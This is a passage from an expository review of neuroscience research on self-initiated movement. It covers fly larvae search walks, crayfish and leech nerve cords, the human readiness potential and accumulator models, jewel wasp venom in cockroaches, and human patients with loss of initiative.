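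Sims and colleagues blocked signaling between neurons genetically, without surgery. Neurons pass most of their signals by releasing small packets of chemicals. The larvae carried an altered protein, Shibire, that is harmless at 22°C but causes neurons to run out of these packets when warm. Larvae with the protein in all their neurons were paralyzed at 30°C and above. Genetic switches confined the protein to the brain and part of the subesophageal ganglion in one group of larvae, and to those regions plus the sensory neurons in another. At 33°C, brain activity fell to about 30 percent of normal in the first group and was undetectable in the second. The method does not block direct electrical connections between neurons.

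Each larva, about two millimeters long, spent an hour on a square of agar 24 centimeters across. The chamber was dark and contained no food, and the researchers switched off its fan to avoid air currents. A camera filmed in infrared light, which larvae cannot see. Larvae with the brain and senses blocked moved more slowly than the others, but still crawled, paused and turned.

The researchers then measured the distance between turns, which they called a step. In a Lévy walk, many short steps cluster together and occasional long ones lead to new areas. The step lengths follow a power law, like the one Maye and colleagues fitted to the intervals between a fly's turns. The walk is truncated if step length has an upper limit, as it must in any real arena.

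The exponent μ determines how a searcher divides its travel between short and long steps. The total distance covered by steps of length *l* is their number times *l*, which is proportional to l^(1−μ). If μ is 2, steps of 1 to 10 millimeters add up to the same distance as steps of 10 to 100 millimeters. If μ is 3, the longer range contributes only a tenth as much, and the animal mostly searches the same ground again. If μ is close to 1, the longer range contributes almost ten times as much, and the animal travels nearly straight, leaving a patch of food soon after finding it. This helps explain why theorists call a value of about 2 optimal. In simulations, that value does well across many arrangements of food, provided food is sparse and the searcher can detect only what is nearby. When food is plentiful, an ordinary random walk is good enough.

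| Larvae | Temperature | Tracks best fitted by a truncated power law | Mean exponent of those tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, two control lines | 22°C | 64 | 1.47 and 1.49 |
| Intact, the same lines | 33°C | 72 | 1.35 and 1.54 |
| Brain and part of subesophageal ganglion blocked | 33°C | 26 | 1.66 |
| Sensory neurons blocked as well | 33°C | 11 | 1.96 |

Sims and colleagues conclude that the circuits of the thorax and abdomen generate a nearly optimal search by themselves, and that the senses modify it when there is something to find. They repeated the experiment after killing neurons in the larvae's brain and sensory system instead of blocking them, and the mean exponent was 2.14.

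The figure of 1.96 is weaker than it looks. Of 30 larvae with the brain and senses blocked, 21 left tracks long enough to analyze, and the average includes only the 11 whose tracks fitted a truncated power law better than the alternatives. For those 11, the fit covered step lengths that differed by a factor of about 16, whereas a common rule of thumb is a factor of 100. Another test measured how quickly the larvae spread out from their starting points. The squared distance grows in proportion to time raised to a power α, which is 1 for an ordinary random walk and greater than 1 for a Lévy walk. α averaged 0.94 for the same 11 larvae, which does not support a Lévy walk.

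The exponent may have risen simply because the larvae were impaired. A higher exponent means relatively fewer long steps, and a slow, impaired larva is likely to take fewer long steps whether or not its circuits suit the search for food. The intact larvae, which have to find food in real life, had exponents further from 2. Sims and colleagues suggest that these larvae sensed the lack of food and took longer steps, and point out that an exponent near 1.5 gives the most consistent results in simulations. If 1.5 and 2 both count as good exponents for searching, it is hard to say which result would have counted against the theory.

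Whatever the exponent, the larvae varied the length of their steps and kept changing direction for an hour, with nothing to find and with their sensory neurons blocked. Irregular exploration in a larva therefore does not require feedback from the body, which might explain some of the order in the tethered flies' turns. It does not require a working brain either, although most of the nervous system was still working. Kohsaka (2023), in *Linking neural circuits to the mechanics of animal behavior*, puts about 8,000 of a newly hatched larva's 10,000 central neurons in the nerve cord.

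Sims and colleagues did not investigate what determines when the larvae turn, but they suggest that activity in the nerve cord fluctuates over many time scales and interrupts crawling at irregular moments. It is unclear whether the crawling was entirely unprompted, because every larva with blocked neurons was warm, and warmth changes the activity of neurons directly, without any sense organ. Intact larvae moved similarly at both temperatures, but that does not show how an isolated nerve cord would behave at the lower one.

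### One stimulus, two behaviors

Isolated tissue can also respond differently to the same stimulus. *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches* describes an experiment by Briggman and colleagues (2005) on a leech nerve cord removed from the body. When they electrically shocked one of its nerves, the cord produced the motor pattern for swimming about as often as the one for crawling. They used voltage-sensitive dyes to record simultaneously from almost all the neurons on one surface of a ganglion in the middle of the cord.

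The combined activity of a small group of neurons predicted whether the cord would produce swimming or crawling an average of 290 milliseconds earlier than any single neuron did. One neuron in the group, cell 208, also influenced the outcome. When Briggman and colleagues raised its voltage, crawling became more likely, and when they lowered it, swimming became more likely. However, a bias from one cell does not explain how the whole group settles on one pattern.

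Brembs argues that no experimenter could control stimuli better than by isolating the cord. The isolated cord has no sense organs through which an unnoticed sound or draft could act, and any supposed internal stimulus would have to come from the nervous system itself. Recordings of intact animals in constant surroundings cannot rule out such stimuli, even in a blank drum. Isolation also narrows down where the variation arises, which a whole fly's torque record could not do.

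But the leech experiment demonstrates variability in behavior, not self-initiation, because a shock preceded every swim and crawl. It may also exaggerate how unpredictable a leech normally is. An intact leech tends to swim in deep water and crawl in shallow water. The isolated cord has no information about depth, and the even split between swimming and crawling could result from that missing cue.

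### Isolation as a disturbance

Cutting a nervous system off from its input often silences it, so experimenters have to stimulate it to produce activity. In *Rigidity and Flexibility*, Knebel, Ayali and colleagues (2017) wanted to record what a locust's leg circuits do without outside influence, but they used a drug, pilocarpine, to start the rhythm. The drug provides no timing signal, but it is still an input. Rhythms in such preparations are often very slow (around one cycle every five seconds, according to *Decentralized control of insect walking*), so they may not be the ones an insect uses to walk.

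An intact animal might also rely on feedback for a movement that its nervous system can produce without it. *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion* describes computer simulations in which a cat's spinal circuits need sensory feedback for slow walking but generate the rhythm without it from about 0.4 meters per second, if the brain drives them strongly enough. On this account, Sherrington was right about slow walking and Brown about faster walking. But once cut off from the brain, the simulated circuits needed feedback at every speed, which is hard to reconcile with the stepping that Brown recorded.

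An isolated nervous system can fail to produce a normal rhythm simply because the tissue is in poor condition. In 1960 Hughes and Wiersma cut the last sensory connection to a crayfish's nerve cord and found that the cord no longer produced the normal rhythm of the swimmerets, the small paddles under the abdomen. They took this as evidence that the rhythm needs sensory feedback. Ikeda and Wiersma later kept isolated cords in better condition, and these produced the complete rhythm without stimulation.

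Activity after isolation is also ambiguous, because the cut may have removed inhibition. Wilson mentions that the nerve cords of mantises and cockroaches spontaneously produce the commands for mating movements, but higher centers normally suppress them. In an intact mantis, the movement might begin because the brain stops suppressing it. To find out why the brain stops at one moment and not another, an experimenter has to leave it connected and record its activity before the animal moves.

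## Brain activity recorded before self-initiated movement

Physiologists have recorded the activity that precedes movement in crayfish, flies, fish, monkeys and people. The most useful recordings are of the same movement both when the experimenter prompts it and when it begins unprompted. If both begin the same way, the unprompted movement may be a response to something nobody noticed. If they begin differently, "self-initiated" describes something about the animal as well as a gap in the observer's knowledge.

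### Crayfish with and without a touch

A crayfish walks when something touches its tail, but it can also start walking unprompted. In *Readiness Discharge for Spontaneous Initiation of Walking in Crayfish*, Kagaya and Takahata (2010) recorded from brain neurons of crayfish on a spherical treadmill. Some neurons became active more than a second before the animal walked unprompted, regardless of direction. These readiness neurons stayed inactive when a touch triggered the walk, and other neurons carried signals from the brain toward the legs. Electrically stimulating the two groups produced different types of walking.

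A touch makes a crayfish walk within a fraction of a second, so no neuron could have responded to the touch a second before the walk. The readiness neurons were still inactive when the prompted walk began, which is more telling, because neurons that were part of a general command to walk should have fired in both cases. Kagaya and Takahata concluded that the brain starts the two kinds of walk through separate, parallel pathways. They also found three neurons that stop walking and one that cancels the effect of the readiness neurons, so readiness activity apparently does not commit the animal to a walk.

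Leg muscle activity also differs between unprompted and touch-evoked walking. Before the legs start to step, their muscles tense without any rhythm. Tomina, Kibayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Chronic electromyographic analysis of circadian locomotor activity in crayfish*, recorded this activity in tethered animals for more than ten days. The tension lasted an average of 1,323 ± 488 milliseconds before unprompted walking and 79 ± 6 milliseconds before walking evoked by touch.

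An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Electromyographic Characterization of Walking Behavior Initiated Spontaneously in Crayfish* (Chikamoto, Kagaya and Takahata, 2008), found a smaller gap. Crayfish moved freely in an aquarium, and the time from the first tension to the first visible leg movement averaged 520 milliseconds before unprompted walking and 119 milliseconds after the touch of a soft brush. The 1.3 seconds may therefore partly reflect the tether or the way of measuring, but both studies found much longer preparation before unprompted walks than before prompted ones.

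Chikamoto and colleagues also placed a piece of liver in the water. The crayfish usually took more than a minute to respond. Their muscles then tensed for 439 milliseconds before their legs moved, which was not reliably different from the time before unprompted walking. A long buildup therefore does not prove that a stimulus played no part. Chikamoto and colleagues suspect that the smell acted on the animal's motivation and not directly on the circuits for walking, much as the light in Skinner's experiment set the occasion for a lever press without forcing it. Tomina and colleagues later treated long muscle tension as the sign of a spontaneous start, and by that test a crayfish that had smelled food would count as having started by itself.

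The first brain recordings did not show whether the readiness neurons generate their activity themselves. To find out, Kagaya and Takahata recorded from inside single neurons while crayfish walked (*Sequential Synaptic Excitation and Inhibition Shape Readiness Discharge for Voluntary Behavior*, 2011). Other neurons excited the readiness neuron before the walk and inhibited it once the walk had begun. In a press release, *随意行動を準備する脳内神経活動をザリガニで発見* (2011), Hokkaido University reported that the activity starts one to two seconds before the walk and attributed it to the network rather than the single cell. The university also cautioned that the work had not explained the will or shown that crayfish and people prepare movements in the same way.

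Because the leg muscles tense so early, the readiness neurons might be responding to feedback from the legs. Kagaya and Takahata proposed instead, in a conference summary titled *Sequential synaptic activation in the brain for voluntary initiation of walking*, that the activity arises within the brain without signals from the nerve centers below. The order of firing fits this proposal. Kagaya (2012) reported in *Neural circuit mechanisms for controlling voluntary behavior in crayfish* that neurons specific to a walking direction fire only after the readiness neurons, so the brain seems to prepare for walking in general before it settles on a direction. A more direct test would be to silence the readiness neurons and see whether the animal stops walking unprompted but still walks when touched.

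### Flies and electric fish

Whole-brain imaging can show how widely brain activity differs between spontaneous and forced movement. In *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* (2023), Aimon, Cheng and colleagues fixed a fruit fly's head to a holder, opened the back of the head and filmed calcium activity across the whole brain. In some trials, the fly could walk on a small ball whenever it liked. In others, a motorized treadmill forced it to walk.

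Activity rose in every brain region when the flies walked. The pattern across regions was almost the same in spontaneous and forced walking, with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. Most of this activity began with the walk or after it, which suggests that it came from walking and the sensations that go with it. A few areas became more active in the half second before a walk, but only when the walk was spontaneous. Several of these areas are around the esophagus, which passes through a fly's brain.

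Aimon and colleagues also cut the connection between the brain and the nerve cord in some flies. These flies still walked when the treadmill moved, though their brains showed hardly any activity, but nobody saw them walk spontaneously. The crickets that Naniwa and Aonuma operated on also stopped walking unprompted. When Chikamoto and colleagues cut the equivalent connections in crayfish, unprompted leg movements became rare and never formed coordinated steps.

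Forced walking is not quite a prompted version of spontaneous walking, because a moving treadmill drags the fly's legs along. A puff of air would have made a fairer comparison, since the fly would then have had to start walking itself. The flies may also have tensed their legs shortly before the ball moved, as crayfish do, in which case some of the early activity may be part of the movement itself.

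The electric fish *Gymnotus* shows outward signs of preparing to move. It emits weak electric pulses to sense its surroundings, so its pulse rate shows how often it samples them. Jun, Longtin and Maler (2014), in *Enhanced attention precedes self-initiated locomotion in an electric fish*, found that the rate switches between a low state and a high one. The fish began to swim only in the high state, which started before the movement did. A sound also raised the pulse rate, but these rises varied less from trial to trial than those before spontaneous swimming.

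Jun and colleagues describe these patterns as hallmarks of volition. A more modest interpretation is that a fish checks its surroundings before it explores. Faster sampling also gives the fish more chances to detect something that triggers a swim, so some of these movements could be responses to what it detected.

### The human readiness potential

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a negative voltage that appears at the scalp about a second before a self-initiated movement. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Similar activity occurs inside the brains of monkeys. Romo and Schultz found neurons there that fire up to three seconds before such a movement, as *Reticular activating system of a central pattern generator* recounts.

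Experiments by Benjamin Libet and his colleagues made the signal famous. They asked people to watch a dot circle a clock face and to move whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, each person said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge, and many people inferred that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

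Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, reanalyzed recordings from 16 people who had performed Libet's task. They waited 7.1 seconds on average before pressing a button, and reported feeling the urge to press about 142 milliseconds before they did. In the 14 people who had a readiness potential, the average signal began at least two seconds before the press.

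The inference from Libet's result treats the start of the ramp as the moment the brain begins to carry out a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, argued that there may be no such moment.

### The accumulator model

They adapted a model of how people judge faint or noisy stimuli, in which evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold. In their version, a quantity *x* stands for the level of activity that prepares a movement. It starts at zero and changes at each small time step by

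Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step and Δx is the change in *x*. The imperative, *I*, is a constant push toward moving, present because the task requires the participant to move eventually. The leak, *k*, reduces *x* in proportion to its level. ξ is a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *c* sets the strength of this noise. The noise term contains a square root because random steps partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of time. When *x* reaches the threshold, the movement follows.

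Without noise, *x* levels off at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. The example uses *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, which are round numbers close to published ones. With these values, the push alone would raise *x* only to 0.2, below the threshold. The table follows one trial with noise, in steps of one second to keep the arithmetic short. The simulations use steps of a thousandth of a second.

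| Second | Push | Leak | Noise | New level of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.14 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.16 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.32 |

The movement comes in the fifth second. If the last random number had been equally large but negative, *x* would have fallen to 0.12 and the movement would have come later. The high value of *x* in the fourth second made a movement more likely but not certain.

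Averaging backward from the movement turns this wandering into a ramp. Every trial ends at the threshold because the researcher chose that end point. Because *x* changes gradually, it must have been close to the threshold just before the end. Several seconds earlier, it could have been at many different levels, which average to roughly the usual level of 0.2 across trials.

The size of the effect can be calculated for a trial that has run long enough for *x* to settle around 0.2. If *x* is 0.3 at some moment, its average level *s* seconds earlier was 0.2 + 0.1 × e^(−0.5s), which gives 0.21 four seconds before, 0.24 two seconds before and 0.26 one second before. Counting only the first time *x* reaches the threshold lowers these figures somewhat but still leaves a ramp. An average taken around moments chosen without regard to movement would be flat. The same kind of ramp appears when temperatures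 are averaged over the days before the hottest day of many different Julys, although nothing started that warming in order to produce a record.

On this account, the decision comes when *x* reaches the threshold, not when the ramp appears to start, because the ramp has no true beginning. The threshold crossing is much closer to the time at which people report an urge, so Libet's result no longer shows that the brain had decided long before the person knew.

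The model reproduced both the shape of the readiness potential and the spread of waiting times. Schurger and colleagues also used it to predict that when an unexpected click told people to press at once, they would respond fastest if *x* was already near the threshold. In a second experiment, fast responses did follow a slow negative drift in the voltage that had begun well before the click.

### The same action, chosen or instructed

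Libet's task gives people no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so noise may have more influence there than in ordinary life. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) used a task in which people had a reason to act. Participants watched a cloud of randomly moving dots and waited for them all to drift left or right. A correct answer earned two pence, but the wait could last up to a minute and the experiment lasted only an hour. Participants could skip the wait and take one penny by pressing two keys at once.

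In other blocks they could skip only when a small cross on the screen turned red. The computer timed the red crosses to match the participant's own earlier skips. As a result, the 22 people in the analysis skipped about equally often in the two conditions (108 and 106 times on average) and after similar waits (7.3 and 7.6 seconds). The conditions differed mainly in what determined when people skipped.

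The readiness potential appeared only before the skips that people timed themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people pressed about 0.7 seconds after the cross turned red, so they had no reason to prepare an instructed skip for most of the two seconds before it.

The variability of the recordings is more informative. Recordings from different trials became more alike as either kind of skip approached, partly because the analysis set each recording to zero at the moment of the press. But they converged more before self-timed skips, starting about 1.5 seconds before the press. This difference did not appear before the dots began to drift, so it is unlikely that people were just in a steadier state throughout the self-timed blocks.

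Khalighinejad and colleagues used the accumulator model to reproduce the stronger convergence, but they had to let the strength of the noise, *c*, change during a trial. In the best fits, *c* fell by 0.03 on average before self-timed skips and rose by 0.02 before instructed ones. The push and the leak also differed between conditions, but those differences would have made self-timed trials less alike. The researchers suggest that the brain reduces its own noise before a self-initiated action. If so, the brain has some influence over the fluctuations that lead to the action.

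The estimate for instructed skips is hard to interpret, however, because the model has no term for the red cross, the main cause of those skips. Falling variability also does not seem to be a general sign of self-initiation. In the electric fish, variability in the pulse rate rose before spontaneous swimming and fell only after the fish had started, although a pulse rate and a scalp voltage are very different measures.

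### How much the noise contributes

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023), Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes object that nobody has measured the fluctuations that the accumulator model depends on. Schurger and colleagues inferred them from the average signal and the waiting times. A scalp electrode also picks up fluctuations from many parts of the brain, most of them unrelated to the decision, so it may never be possible to link a particular fluctuation to a particular movement using scalp recordings.

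Bogler and colleagues also argue that descriptions of the model exaggerate the role of noise. In the trial worked through above, the push added 0.50 over five seconds and the noise only 0.13, while the leak removed 0.31. Across 10,000 trials that they simulated with the published parameters, the push contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about zero, and in many trials the net effect of the noise was to hold the movement back. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. Both are needed to open the door, but the strong person supplies most of the force.

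The noise still matters for timing. In this model, the push is the same in every trial, so only the noise can explain why one wait lasts three seconds and another twelve. The push matters more for explaining why the person moved at all.

Their other objection is that a model with no noise during the wait fits about as well. In a linear ballistic accumulator, each trial begins with a random starting level and a random slope, and activity rises in a straight line to the threshold. With a threshold of 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and rises by 1 per step reaches the threshold after 4,000 steps, and one that starts at the same level and rises by 2 reaches it after 2,000. This model also produces a realistic readiness potential and spread of waiting times. It explains the click experiment too, since a person whose activity is already closer to the threshold needs less of a further rise to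 reach it.

The ballistic model keeps the random element but moves it to the beginning of the trial. This changes the answer to Libet's question, because the moment of movement would then be fixed as soon as the wait began, even earlier than Libet supposed. In both models, however, the visible start of the averaged ramp does not mark a decision.

Recordings from rats have not settled which model is better. Murakami and colleagues studied rats that could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Schurger interprets one set of neurons in their data as behaving like the input to an accumulator and another as behaving like its output. Bogler and colleagues reply that most of the activity that predicted how long the rats waited occurred around or before the start of the trial, when an accumulator should have accumulated little.

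In crayfish, researchers can record the fluctuations inside a readiness neuron, which human scalp recordings cannot show. Kagaya, Kubota and Nakajima (2022), in *Self-organized criticality for dendritic readiness potential*, recorded the signals coming into such a neuron while the animal rested in the dark. They counted 4,427 surges of very different sizes and compared them to avalanches on a steep sandpile, where adding one grain may move a few others or bring down a whole slope, and an observer who cannot see every grain cannot tell which will happen. If large avalanches make up the buildup before a walk, the buildup has no definite starting point, just as in the accumulator model.

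The theory behind the sandpile predicts a particular relation between the sizes and durations of the surges. This relation held for 49 of 76 brain neurons but not for the accumulator model's fluctuations. The recordings show only that the activity has the predicted statistics, not that a particular surge led to a particular walk, so they fill only part of the gap that Bogler and colleagues identified.

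Neurons for reflexes, including one for escape, also satisfied the relation. Kagaya and colleagues therefore think that reflex circuits are part of the same network as the circuits for voluntary walking, rather than parallel to them. This partly revises the 2010 conclusion. Different neurons may still start the two kinds of walk, as the earlier recordings showed, but against the same background of fluctuating activity.

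In *Probing for intentions* (2025), Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz returned to the question of awareness. They asked people to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On about half the trials, a tone sounded before the key press, and participants had to hold back the movement and say whether they had already been preparing it. Earlier experiments of this kind had found a readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes, which suggested that the signal reflects a conscious intention.

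Gavenas and colleagues separated the trials in which people pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, presumably because the tone came too late for them to stop. Only these trials showed a buildup before the tone. Trials in which people stopped and then said they had been preparing showed none. Mixing the two kinds of trial brought the buildup back, which may explain the earlier findings. The experiment could have missed a weak buildup, because this analysis included only 20 people and they reported preparing in relatively few trials. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the early readiness potential marks the start of a conscious intention. Gavenas and colleagues think it more likely that people consult the accumulating activity when someone asks them about their intention.

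### Random timing, orderly readiness

If something like the accumulator model is right, the moment of starting can be partly random even though the readiness to start is not. In the worked example, *x* usually stayed near 0.2 and fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the threshold of 0.3 was one standard deviation away. Without the push, *x* would hover around zero, three standard deviations below the threshold, and would seldom reach it. If the push doubled, *x* would reach 0.3 in two steps even without noise. Whatever sets the push therefore determines whether the system acts often, rarely or almost at once.

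Crayfish become more and less active in a daily rhythm, even in constant light or constant darkness. The long muscle tension that precedes unprompted walking persisted in both conditions, which led Tomina and colleagues to conclude that the rhythm acts on the mechanism that starts walking spontaneously, not on the animal's sensitivity to touch. An internal clock seems to adjust how ready a crayfish is to walk. The electric fish moved at random intervals, with no reliable link between one interval and the next, but every movement began in the high state of sampling. The people who skipped a long wait were trading money for time, but that trade did not determine the exact moment they pressed, such as 7.3 seconds.

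The crayfish and the fish moved without being asked, but the people in Libet's task pressed because an experimenter had told them to. They chose only when to press. Human readiness potentials are therefore evidence mainly about how a brain times an action, and much less about where its reason to act comes from. Recordings cannot settle the philosophical question of whether an action can still be the agent's own if its timing depends on noise.

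The model also suggests how an animal could stop initiating movement but still respond to stimuli. If the push were weaker or the threshold higher, ordinary fluctuations would almost never start a movement. A touch still could, either by adding a large input or by acting through a separate pathway. Cockroaches stung by a certain wasp behave much like this: they no longer walk unprompted, although they are not paralyzed.

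## Injuries and venoms that remove initiative but spare responding

Animals seldom moved unprompted after physiologists removed their cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens described pigeons in this condition in 1824. A pigeon flew when he threw it into the air, walked when he pushed it and swallowed food that he put into its beak. Otherwise it sat still and did not eat the food around it. Flourens concluded that the bird had lost its will and its perception.

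In the 1860s the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without hemispheres were just as passive and just as capable. A frog croaked each time he stroked its back, and it climbed to keep its balance when he tilted the board under it. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that someone unfamiliar with frogs might at first notice nothing wrong with such an animal. When something made it move, it jumped well and steered around obstacles. It almost entirely lacked motion "unprovoked by any present incitation of sense". James compared it to an organ, because the right stimulus produced a fixed response almost as reliably as pulling out a stop produces a certain tone. But the frog did not respond to everything, and would not snap at a fly crawling over its nose.

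James also reported evidence that the stillness could be temporary. Max Schrader had kept such animals alive for longer after the operation, and his frogs eventually caught flies and buried themselves as winter approached. His pigeons were drowsy for the first few days, then walked around the room tirelessly. They avoided bumping into things but walked around another pigeon just as they did a stone. The birds could start moving, but they seemed to have lost any sense of what to approach or flee.

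### Where the jewel wasp's venom acts

Removing the hemispheres takes away much besides initiative. The sting of the jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, has a more selective effect on the American cockroach. The female stings the cockroach in the thorax, which briefly paralyzes its front legs, and then in the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour, then hardly ever starts walking by itself for three to seven days. The wasp breaks off the cockroach's antennae, grips one of the stumps and leads it to a nest, where she lays an egg on it. The larva later eats the cockroach alive. If an experimenter removes the egg, the cockroach recovers.

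Researchers traced the venom by injecting wasps with radioactive amino acids, which made their venom radioactive. About 80 percent of it ended up in the host's brain and the rest in the subesophageal ganglion, according to Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*. Within the brain, it concentrated in and around the central complex, a region that combines sensory information and helps control walking.

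In *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, Gal and Libersat (2010) studied the sub-esophageal ganglion, which receives the smaller dose of venom. When they removed it from cockroaches before offering them to wasps, the head sting lasted 196 seconds on average instead of 39. Cutting the nerves just behind the ganglion did not change the sting's duration, so the wasps were apparently searching for the ganglion itself.

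Next, Gal and Libersat injected procaine, a local anesthetic, into the ganglion of unstung cockroaches. The time the animals spent walking in a ten-minute trial fell from 4.4 minutes to 0.4, and the distance they ran when touched on the abdomen fell from 30 centimeters to 2. Both effects wore off within an hour. Cockroaches injected with venom in the same ganglion walked for about 0.1 minutes in half an hour, compared with 7 minutes for those injected with a harmless solution. In cockroaches that wasps had stung, neurons in the ganglion fired about half as often as normal.

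Injections into the brain did not reduce walking, which is odd because most of the venom goes there. Gal and Libersat noted that insects without a brain tend to walk freely, but Naniwa and Aonuma's crickets did not after their brains were disconnected. Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel (2018), from the same laboratory as the injection study, later reported in *Mind Control* that procaine or venom does reduce unprompted walking if it goes into the central complex. The earlier brain injections were fairly large and may also have reached nearby regions that inhibit walking. Rana and colleagues add that procaine in the subesophageal ganglion also blocks signals descending from the brain, so that experiment cannot show whether the ganglion or the brain matters more.

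Rana and colleagues placed electrodes in the central complex of tethered cockroaches, injected venom there and recorded from 35 neurons in 21 animals for two hours. Average firing fell from 6.3 impulses per second to 2.9 in the first ten minutes. It then rebounded for about 20 minutes, roughly when a stung cockroach would be grooming, before falling again and staying low. In other cockroaches, stung by wasps four to six hours earlier, the neurons running from the head to the thorax fired 33 percent less than in unstung animals.

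Rana and colleagues propose that the venom quiets the central complex, which then excites the walking circuits less, so the neurons driving the legs also become less active. They acknowledge that they cannot prove causality, and one of their results fits this account poorly. In the first few minutes, when the central complex was at its quietest, activity in the leg neurons rose. Activity in the central complex and the leg neurons did decline together later, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.56) and based on only six animals.

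### What stung cockroaches can still do

Stung cockroaches can still make many movements, and triggering them takes nearly the normal amount of stimulation. Yong (2008), in *The wasp that walks cockroaches*, describes earlier experiments by Gal and Libersat in which stung cockroaches turned upside down kicked to right themselves as vigorously as normal ones. When the researchers blew air over the sensitive hairs at the cockroaches' hind ends to make them fly, the wing muscles contracted with normal strength and frequency.

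Walking was much harder to elicit. Gal and Libersat put cockroaches in a chamber and electrified half the floor. An hour after the sting, it took almost five times the usual voltage to make a cockroach walk to safety, and after four hours, ten times. The shocks still made the leg muscles contract normally. By 72 hours, the voltage needed was back to normal.

In water, most stung cockroaches started swimming at once but soon stopped. Normal cockroaches spent about 90 percent of the time trying to escape, while stung ones swam for about 10 seconds in every minute. Libersat and Gal, in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts*, report that the swimming cockroaches moved their legs in the normal coordinated pattern. Between bouts they floated, sometimes moving their antennae as if exploring. They still righted themselves vigorously when the researchers took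 them out of the water and turned them over, so fatigue does not explain the short bouts. The venom evidently affects whether a cockroach continues an action as well as whether it starts one.

The venom also weakens responses to threats. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* (2022) compared 15 unstung cockroaches with 9 stung ones, all tethered on a slippery surface. Unstung cockroaches ran for an average of 8.8 seconds after a touch on the abdomen and 11.1 seconds after a cut there. Stung cockroaches moved their legs for about 0.3 seconds in both cases. When the experimenters cut off an antenna, the stung cockroaches did not run. The neurons that carry injury signals toward the brain still responded normally, but the response in the central complex was weaker and shorter.

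The venom separates walking from righting and flying more clearly than it separates unprompted from prompted behavior, so a stung cockroach is not a clean example of lost initiative with intact responding. A higher threshold for walking in the accumulator model would have this effect, because it would hold back prompted walks too. Damage confined to something like the crayfish's readiness neurons might separate unprompted from prompted behavior more cleanly.

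The venom may also work by exploiting the cockroach's ordinary resting state. Emanuel and Libersat (2017), in *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?*, brushed the abdomens of awake, resting and stung cockroaches. Awake animals ran at the first touch in all 42 trials. Resting ones usually needed several touches but failed to run in only 1 of 76 trials. Stung ones failed to run in 26 of 29 trials, even after repeated touches. A neuron that maintains posture fired 18.2 times per second in awake cockroaches, 8.4 times in resting ones and 2.3 times in stung ones.

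Emanuel and Libersat suggest that the stung state could be an extreme form of rest. In 2010, Gal and Libersat rejected a sleep-like explanation, partly because stung cockroaches did not take up the resting posture, but Emanuel and Libersat later described the postures as similar. If the stung state is a form of rest, the lack of spontaneous walking is weaker evidence for a separate mechanism of initiative, since rest reduces both prompted and unprompted activity. But rest alone doesn't easily explain why a cockroach that rights itself immediately does not run when cut.

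### People who act when someone asks them to

Some people with brain damage may sit in the same place all day without speaking or starting anything, yet they answer questions and carry out tasks when asked. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, groups of neurons deep in the brain that help control movement and motivation.

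The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981, according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*. By coincidence, the first patient's brain disorder also began with a wasp sting. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) describes him as a previously healthy young man who developed what it calls a "mental vacuum" and unusually strong compulsions, although his intellect and emotions were almost normal.

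*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes three years of follow-up of another patient, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. He did not complain about his condition, but when doctors asked, he said that he was ill and that his mind felt completely empty. He also said that he had no feelings, but that he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His voice was very quiet, but he could raise it briefly when asked.

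LD's test results show that his responses were not fully intact either. The table gives some of them, with the average for healthy people.

| Test | Healthy average | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental state | 28 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Longest string of digits repeated | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Reasoning with visual patterns | 100 | not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | not tested | 15 | 13 |
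| Words recalled with and without cues | 46 | not tested | 40 | 40 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | not tested | 3 | 9 |

At four months, LD's lack of initiative was so severe that he completed only part of the first assessment, even with an examiner there to prompt him. Later he repeated digits and solved visual puzzles about as well as other people, but did poorly when he had to produce words himself.

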